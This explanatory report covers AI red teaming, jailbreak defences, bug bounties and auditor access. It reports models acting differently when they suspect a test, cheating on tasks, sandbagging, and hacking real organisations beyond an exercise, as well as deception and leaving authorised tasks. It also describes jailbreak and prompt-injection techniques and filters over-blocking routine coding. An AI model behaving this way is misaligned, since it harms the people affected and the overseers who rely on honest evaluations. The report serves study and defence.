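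The requests may not measure what they are supposed to either. Those same 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft team thought only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model that helps with such requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses.

A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This could happen if the judge recognized 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counted 16% of failed ones as successes, while the figures for the second model were 90% and 30%. In practice, judges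 have often mistaken one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The paper recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack.

A fair comparison between models needs the same goals, conditions, number of attempts and definition of success, plus a judge whose errors on each model are known. Contests meet most of these requirements, but vendors' claims about different products and developers' claims about their own models usually don't.

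### What more attempts can't fix

Larger samples reduce chance error, but they don't show how a model would respond to different kinds of attack. Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the upper limit on the success rate applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. In CAISI's experiment on agent hijacking, the best ready-made attack worked 11% of the time, while a new attack worked 81% of the time. Running the ready-made attack a thousand more times would have given a very precise estimate of its success rate, but a capable attacker could have used the new one instead.

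The testers may also be weaker than the real adversary. The retailer's firm had three weeks, about a quarter of the time that Aim's researchers spent on Copilot. If a team fails to break a system, that is decent evidence that attackers with similar skill, time and access would fail too, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would. The gap can widen after the test, since anyone can buy access to a better attacker model when one comes out.

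A test result also goes out of date when the developer updates the model or the retailer gives the agent a new tool, because it describes the earlier system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends putting more weight on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

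Finally, testers can test a different version of a system from the one the public uses. On the eve of the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. That interface can lack instructions and protections that Anthropic adds to its own app.

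Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because most voters use the app and a test of the developer interface could exaggerate how often Claude misleads them. But the non-profit says it got similar results on the web version, and if so, the choice of interface explains little of the error rate. The developer interface also matters because a campaign group might build a voter-information tool on it. It would still be a mistake to present a result from either the app or the developer interface as a finding about the other.

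Companies made the same argument about Proof News' tests during the 2024 campaign, according to its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta and Google representatives said they expected the consumer versions of their chatbots to best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that the company hoped to improve the developer interface later. Since this dispute is predictable, testers would do well to test both the consumer and developer interfaces from the start and report the results separately.

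Readers need to interpret a developer's own figures with the same care. In an election test, Anthropic judged 100% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses and 99.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's to be appropriate. These scores don't contradict the non-profit's, because a model can respond appropriately to a question about voting and still give last year's deadline.

### Models that suspect a test

In some tests, the model may also work out that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by leaving it alone with a task and an opportunity to cheat. 凤凰网 adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were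 reading its chain of thought. In the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

A model can conclude that it is probably in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 faked its behaviour 96% of the time. Anthropic's system card for the model has a more relevant figure. Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal states to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. A judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives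 little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. This seems fair, since readers can't correct for the effect if they don't know its direction.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on how large the effect is and finds the evidence mixed. In one study, getting open-weight reasoning models to write that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In another, this kind of awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A third found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the effect depends on what kind of test the model suspects. Suspecting a safety test and suspecting a capability test were both associated with more refusals, but they were related to compliance in different ways. A single percentage for "awareness" can therefore hide a change in the kind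 of awareness that matters for safety.

A small experiment suggests that the effect may be growing in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative. If they hold up, someone testing Fable 5.2 in an obviously artificial setting could underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

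A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, notes that a model may misbehave because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. Something like this may have happened at AISI in the summer of 2026. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

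Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their case is strong, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that doesn't care.

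Evaluation awareness weakens conclusions about how a model behaves unprompted, such as whether it is honest or stays within its permissions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need deeper access to deal with the problem.

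A successful attack mostly remains good evidence. If the retailer's agent sends a refund, the money leaves the account whether or not the agent treated the customer as real. Attackers can also encourage an agent to treat real customers as fake, as one contestant did with the simulation template in the 2025 injection competition. The result therefore still matters even if the agent complied only because it treated the customers as fake and would be more careful with real ones.

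Failed attacks are harder to interpret. If the model refused partly because it detected signs of a test, real attackers may meet fewer refusals than the testers did. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link evaluation awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. If a filter or the payment service stopped the attack, whether the model detected a test hardly matters. It would therefore help if testers recorded what stopped each failed attack.

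### Is red teaming "security theatre"?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, is the usual source for applying the phrase to AI red teaming, but its criticism is narrower than many people who repeat it suggest. Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red teaming as a "panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theatre, but they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors.

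Other critics think that testers look for the wrong problems. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams concentrate on technical flaws in models. They also regard red teaming as only a small part of the tools needed. A 2023 critique by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, drew on the public exercise at DEF CON to argue that red teaming can't effectively assess harms that arise once people use AI in society. This is convincing for some harms. If a chatbot gives slightly worse career advice to women, for instance, there may be no single conversation that looks like a failure.

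*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, answers part of the criticism. The team describes its job as imitating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond benchmark tests of a model alone. In the same month the paper came out, Aim discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft's own Copilot. This suggests that one team's failure to find a flaw proves little and that it's worth having a second team look. It is weaker evidence that red teaming fails, since Aim's attack gave Microsoft a specific flaw to fix, which no review of company policies would have done.

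Red teaming can also measure progress without proving that a system is secure. When the UK government announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, it said that the time AISI's red teamers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of expert work won't stop a government, but it will stop many casual attackers. Without red teaming, developers would hardly know about the improvement.

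A test had a purpose if a bad result would have changed a decision, for example by leading the developer to delay the release or the retailer to lower the refund limit. Even a test by excellent testers was mostly for show if the launch date was fixed and nobody had time to repair anything.

### What a report can properly claim

The table assumes that the testers have dealt with judge error.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs other evidence |
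|---|---|---|
| One confirmed attack | This version of the system has this flaw | How many other flaws it has |
| No successes in 300 independent attempts | Attacks like these work less than about 1% of the time | The system is secure |
| A lower success rate than the previous version, under the same conditions | The new version resists these attacks better | It resists new kinds of attack better |
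| Expert testers needed seven hours to break in | The safeguards can delay attackers with similar skill and access | They would delay a government for as long |
| Good behaviour in a test that the model may have recognised | The model can behave well in this setting | It behaves well in ordinary use |

The retailer's testers could fairly report that two people and an attacker model spent most of three weeks on the agent, that they found a repeatable way to steal refunds, and that the same email failed 50 times after the fix. These findings don't prove that the agent is safe from prompt injection. If the retailer's insurer wants assurance that nobody can trick the agent into refunding an order that was never returned, it should read the payment service's code.

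## Do the fixes hold once a flaw is found?

The retailer fixed its refund flaw with a rule in the payment service, which an engineer can read and check. A developer whose chatbot gives advice on nerve agents can't write a rule like that, because dangerous answers have no fixed form. The developer has to combine several fixes, each of which works only some of the time.

### What a developer can change

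*Retraining* teaches the model to refuse an attack. It works best against attacks like those in the training data, and it adds nothing to the cost of each request. But the model may learn to refuse harmless questions that resemble attacks. Retraining is usually slow, since the developer has to train the model and then repeat its other tests. It also doesn't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

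*Filters* are separate programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block any that look harmful. A developer can replace a filter without changing the main model. In June 2026 Anthropic trained one against a newly reported way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards and had it ready in under three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The drawback is that filters also block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Fable notifies the user of the block and passes the request to an older model, which makes wrong blocks less disruptive, but the June filter flags more routine coding and debugging than the previous one did.

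*Limits on permissions* restrict what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. They work well against prompt injection, because an attacker can't make an agent send money if it has no permission to send any. A company that controls the agent's tools can often add a limit within a day. However, legitimate users also lose whatever the limit forbids, as the retailer's customers with broken glassware found. Limits also don't prevent jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful.

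*Monitoring and account bans* catch people who keep trying. A ban takes effect at once, but the user may already have the answer they wanted or may open another account. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and that this policy harms its relations with customers.

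*Delaying or withdrawing a model* stops all attacks on it immediately, but also blocks all legitimate use. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July.

### Twelve defences, retested

Researchers have published many defences with attack success rates close to zero, but they usually tested them against a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks not designed for that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports a retest of 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

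| Kind of defence | Defences retested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its real task or tell it to refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the other two |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the other three |
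| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The contrast is clearest on a benchmark of simulated office tasks that both the old and new attacks used. Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2%. Stacking several filters didn't help much, since the adaptive attacks still got past the combination.

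The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human attackers collectively succeeded every time, though this required only one success by any of several hundred people. This is good evidence that automated testing alone misses flaws, but it doesn't mean that a typical contestant would beat the search.

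Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, but did not measure how hard it was. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let the search use the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A real attacker would often have neither. They accept that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A company buying a filter should still ignore a success rate based only on fixed attacks, particularly when the vendor ran the test.

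### Anthropic's classifier challenges

Anthropic has tested one kind of filter, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, in public more thoroughly than any of those 12. The name comes from a written "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to generate thousands of example requests and answers in each category, and Anthropic trains the filters on them.

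In the first challenge, Anthropic gave invited attackers ten forbidden questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version increased refusals by 0.38%, a difference that could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

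Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took 3,700 hours. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique that Anthropic considered borderline. All four succeeded in the last two days, so a five-day demonstration would have produced a clean result. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

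The conditions favored the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate anyone who repeatedly triggered them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes what changed afterwards. Further testing had revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a filter reading only the answer. Anthropic built a filter that reads each answer together with the request. This cost about 50% more to run, so the team added a cheap first check and sent only suspicious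 conversations to the expensive filter. In the final version, the first check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity.

To test each version, the team paid people to try to make it answer eight questions. A technique counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Techniques that answered all eight questions |
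|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe first, then a stronger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, and it added only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest version in the table. This is a large practical improvement, since a developer is much more likely to leave a filter on if it needs little computation and rarely annoys users.

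The evidence that the final version is also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If it had let through high-risk attacks at the same rate as the oldest version, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty hunters also weren't the strongest attackers available. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and much effort.

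These results conflict less with *The Attacker Moves Second* than they first appear to. Nasr and colleagues counted success one test case at a time, while Anthropic's main measure required a single technique to work across most or all of a set of questions. Anthropic's measure suits weapons, because someone trying to make one needs many correct answers in a row. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic's team tried two such attacks on a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Stealing a company's files, however, takes only one success, so a filter that does well by Anthropic's measure could still be a poor defence for an agent.

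In the newest comparison, from July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI is a research organisation that had earlier red-teamed versions of Anthropic's filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. Strong safeguards against severe misuse are therefore possible, but some leading developers still don't have them.

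### Bounties become permanent and private

After the demonstration, Anthropic ran a bounty round on filters it had not yet released, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now runs continuously and offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a version that matches the company's latest model and filters.

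OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

A permanent bounty is better than an occasional one because models and filters keep changing. Anthropic has sole discretion over what earns a reward in its private programme. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The secrecy protects the public from working attacks on biology safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how many people tried, how many succeeded or how long the fixes took unless Anthropic publishes the figures, as it did for the 2025 demonstration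 and in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

### How outsiders report a flaw

Aim Security published EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it. Security researchers call this practice *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This works well when only one company has to fix the flaw. But a jailbreak often works on models from several developers, as some attacks did in the 2025 injection competition. If the finder tells only one developer, the others stay exposed.

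Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields at OpenAI's bounty to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Most asked for no detail about the model beyond its name, although developers said they also needed to know the version and whether the person had used it through a website, a developer interface or another company's product. Many AI researchers didn't know some of the systems existed.

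FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues released in June 2026, is meant to replace this duplication with a single report. It builds on a 2025 proposal for third-party flaw disclosure, also led by Longpre, and like that proposal it covers every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. The finder first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The finder can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, in a format their software can read.

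The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default.

A better reporting form won't help someone who isn't allowed to send it. If a participant in Anthropic's private bounty discovers a jailbreak that also works on Google's models, the non-disclosure agreement appears to prevent them from telling Google without Anthropic's permission. Bounty rules could easily let participants notify other affected developers in confidence.

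Standards may lead more companies to set up a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. A European standard from late 2025, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organisations that follow it to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities and what will happen to the reports. According to Woolslayer, in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, it also calls for developers to plan for flaws in models they can't easily update. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes, and acknowledges that the standard isn't a legal requirement.

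### Should researchers have a safe harbour?

Outsiders who work without a contract or a bounty can get into trouble for finding a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers had policies that fully protected independent researchers. Terms of service often prohibited jailbreaking, even for people who wanted to report the result, and companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. But in conventional software security, many companies promise not to pursue good-faith researchers, and the US Justice Department has legal safeguards for them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection in AI.

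The argument for a safe harbour is that researchers who fear losing their accounts will avoid the questions most likely to trigger a ban, which are often the most important ones. Developers then hear mainly from people they have invited.

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that a developer can't tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account, criminals would claim it too, and monitoring would lose much of its value. A safe harbour might also encourage people to collect dangerous answers, or to publish a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw.

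Conditions can address most of these concerns. Stanford HAI asks for protection of good-faith research, and a developer could define good faith as reporting promptly, leaving other users' data alone and not publishing dangerous details. It could keep its filters and automatic suspensions running and restore researchers' accounts on appeal, so a criminal who never files a report would gain nothing.

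The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where just having a good answer could be dangerous. Vetting applicants, as the private bounties do, seems reasonable there, although it again lets the developer choose its testers. A company can also promise not to sue, but it can't exempt anyone from criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material would still be illegal, so FLARE-AI directs people who find it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

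### When a finding changes a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes shelve a model because of bad results, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated the same results from an outsider.

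Outsiders did change the release of Claude Fable 5, though the change was unplanned. Anthropic says that before the launch on 9 June 2026, the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude, got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

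Anthropic thought this was a serious overreaction. It said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, but another lab could check its claim about the models by giving them the same task, though that would not settle whether the company had responded properly.

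The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Given the findings of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a more useful figure would be how often skilled people who know about the new filter can get round it. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which may eventually provide something close to that figure.

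The dispute was hard to resolve because nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some new models, which Fortune (2026) presents as an attempt to avoid another delay.

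A common scale would help outsiders predict what will happen when they report a flaw. But its first criterion would give a jailbreak a low score if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing. This makes sense for judging how much one attack adds to the danger, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's finding would have scored low. It also means that a developer's flaws look less serious each time a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards. FAR.AI broke two such models for less than $300 each.

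## How much access do outside testers need and get?

What an outsider can check depends on the access the developer gives them. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in Claude or ChatGPT, but chatting with a model can't confirm some of the claims developers make, such as that the model has no hidden goals or that staff followed the company's safety rules before releasing it.

### Four levels of access

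With *black-box* access, a tester sends inputs and reads the outputs. This is enough to confirm that an attack works, as the retailer's testers did when the agent refunded an order nobody had returned.

*Gray-box* access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its written reasoning or the probability it gave each word. Suppose a developer says its model failed a biology test because it lacks the knowledge. A tester who sees only the outputs can't distinguish this from *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. A tester who can also read the reasoning may find signs that the model failed on purpose. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since the written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects a model's answers.

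*White-box* access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the signals that pass through it as it runs). This helps testers check whether a model has a hidden goal. Goyal, Cen and Ho describe an experiment on a language model with such a goal in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). A team with the weights and training data found the goal, but the team limited to the developer interface did not. The experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful team also had the training data.

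*Outside-the-box* access covers material around the model, such as training data, logs, internal documents and special versions of the model. A tester needs it to check a claim like "these are the only incidents we have had". In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

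### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, while a black-box tester has to guess. The tester can also retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that its refusals hide, and study its internals to understand why it fails. Training records and the developer's own test results can help the tester decide where to look. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is weaker evidence of safety when the tester's access was limited.

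One argument for black-box testing is that it imitates most real attackers well, because they have only black-box access too. This argument is good for the retailer's agent but less convincing for a frontier model, whose attackers together have far more time than the testers. Giving testers access to the model's internals can partly make up for that difference in time. The argument also doesn't apply to some of the most important claims, such as those about hidden goals, because they don't involve an attacker.

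Developers worry most about theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and account monitoring, and every extra person or laptop with access gives thieves another target. *Frontier AI Auditing* says at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. Developers also want to keep their methods from competitors, who may hire the same auditors. Privacy law and export controls can limit what developers may show, and to whom.

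These concerns are reasonable, but they apply to some kinds of access more than others. A tester can read safety documents at the company's offices, or send code for the company to run on its own computers, without the weights leaving the company. Black-box access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary interfaces to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Theft of the weights isn't a concern for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because outsiders already have white-box access to them, though they usually still lack the logs and training records.

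Cost is the developers' weakest objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. OpenAI or Google could easily afford either. Delays and demands on senior staff's time are probably more of a burden.

### How much does each kind of access help?

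Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They simulated auditors by training a *probe*, here a small neural network, to answer an audit question from whatever the auditor could see. They varied three things:

- Access started with the model's output, then added the scores or probabilities behind it, then its hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output.
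- Data was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had.
- Compute was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

The team trained probes at every combination of access and data, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve connects high access and little data with low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

The first task was to estimate the gap in how a classifier treats two groups of people, measured as the absolute difference between its average predictions for the two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Using a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals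 cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is defined entirely by the classifier's outputs.

The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When asked how its classifier responds to one case, the developer reports the response to a similar case that gets the opposite verdict. The team measured success by the chance that the probe rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the verdict scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the raw score behind the verdict added an average of 0.08 across budgets, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More data helped little after about 100 queries.

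The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
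| The hidden layer nearest the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, having 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. Each layer beyond that one added 0.01 or less, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The gains varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. For Mistral's model, extra data could replace the hidden layers.

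These results suggest that a developer that won't hand over its weights could share the activity of one layer for a few thousand conversations and still give an auditor most of the benefit of full access in this kind of test. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, the scores for two of the models fell to about 0.5. Extra transcripts often lowered these scores slightly, perhaps because the probes learned to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie.

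A real auditor wouldn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, and would rarely have thousands of labelled examples. The curves also show the best of 64 runs at each combination, which overstates how well an auditor would usually do. The exact trade-offs therefore probably won't hold for a frontier model. The finding that different audits need different resources is more likely to hold, and it implies that a rule requiring "white-box access" for every audit would provide more than some audits need and too little for others.

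### What testers were getting in January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* found that most outside evaluators had the same access as the public. The few with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and developers often gave them only days for an assessment. The deepest private arrangements the paper identified combined testing through the developer interface with some written reasoning, model versions without safeguards, a few internal documents, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

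Even ordinary testing was difficult. Developers set low limits on the number of requests, updated models in the middle of a test, or switched to weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling anyone. They often declined to rule out training on the evaluators' questions. Published reports often lacked the details another team would need to repeat the work. Most assessments were one-off checks of a model, and the paper identified none that explicitly assessed a frontier company's safety culture.

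Access to internal documents is also less useful if the company's promises are vague, because an auditor can't easily establish whether a company kept a promise that it "may consider" pausing development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%.

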